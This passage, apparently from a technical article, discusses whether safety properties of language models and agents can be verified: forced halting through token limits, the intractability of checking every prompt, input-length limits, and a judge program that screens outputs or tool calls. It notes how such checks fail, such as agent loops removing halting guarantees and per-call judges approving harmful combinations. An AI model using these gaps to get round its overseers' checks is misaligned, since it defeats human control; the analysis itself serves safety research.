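where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $t$ is the running time. If no reward exceeds 100, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the cost outweighs every possible reward from step 47 onwards. This is a weaker guarantee than a counter, because it works only if the system actually maximises this function. A trained model might do so only approximately and carry on past that point.

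For one prompt under greedy decoding, verification is decidable if the model is forced to halt, and an ordinary token limit is enough for a single call. Melo and colleagues note that current software imposes such a limit but warn that an agent loop around the model can remove the guarantee of halting. To keep that guarantee, a limit must therefore cover the outermost loop, including all calls after a compaction and every program the model starts.

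Checking all prompts still takes a lot of computation. An $L$-bit input has $2^L$ possible values, and Melo and colleagues describe checking them all as "decidable, though intractable". To keep verification practical, they suggest limits on the order of $2^{80}$ possibilities instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more than $2^{80}$ five-token prompts. Better methods can avoid listing every prompt, but the problem is NP-complete even for a budget of one token.

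If prompts can have any length, forced halting doesn't guarantee that other properties are decidable. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, which is true for inputs of limited size, as in their neural-network example, but not in general. A program can simulate a Turing machine for more steps when its prompt is longer, as with the queue whose length matches the prompt, and then stop. It halts on every prompt, but no general method can decide whether some prompt makes such a program write X.

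A step limit would solve this problem for an ordinary program, which can read at most 1,000 symbols in 1,000 steps. A limit on output tokens doesn't solve it for a transformer, because a single forward pass reads the whole prompt. The limit on input length, such as GPT-6 Astra's 922,000 tokens, is therefore as important for decidability as the limit on output.

The limit also has to be a specific number. Asking whether a model is safe for every possible $T$ is the same as asking whether it ever writes X, which is undecidable in general. Similarly, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) shows in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can correctly and efficiently certify highly capable systems across all finite hardware configurations, even though every real computer is finite. The proof uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that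 no algorithm can determine for every first-order formula whether it is true in all finite structures. This obstacle doesn't apply to a verifier who only has to check one computer of known size.

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid checking all prompts in advance. A second program, the judge, examines each output before anyone receives it and replaces unacceptable outputs with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always halt, every output the system releases passes the judge, whatever the prompt. The value of this guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and they consider defining one the main practical difficulty. A system that always returned the default would also satisfy the guarantee without finishing any task.

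For agents, the judge has to act earlier, because sending an email or deleting a file takes effect before the run ends. A judge that examines each tool call separately can approve actions that are harmful only in combination.
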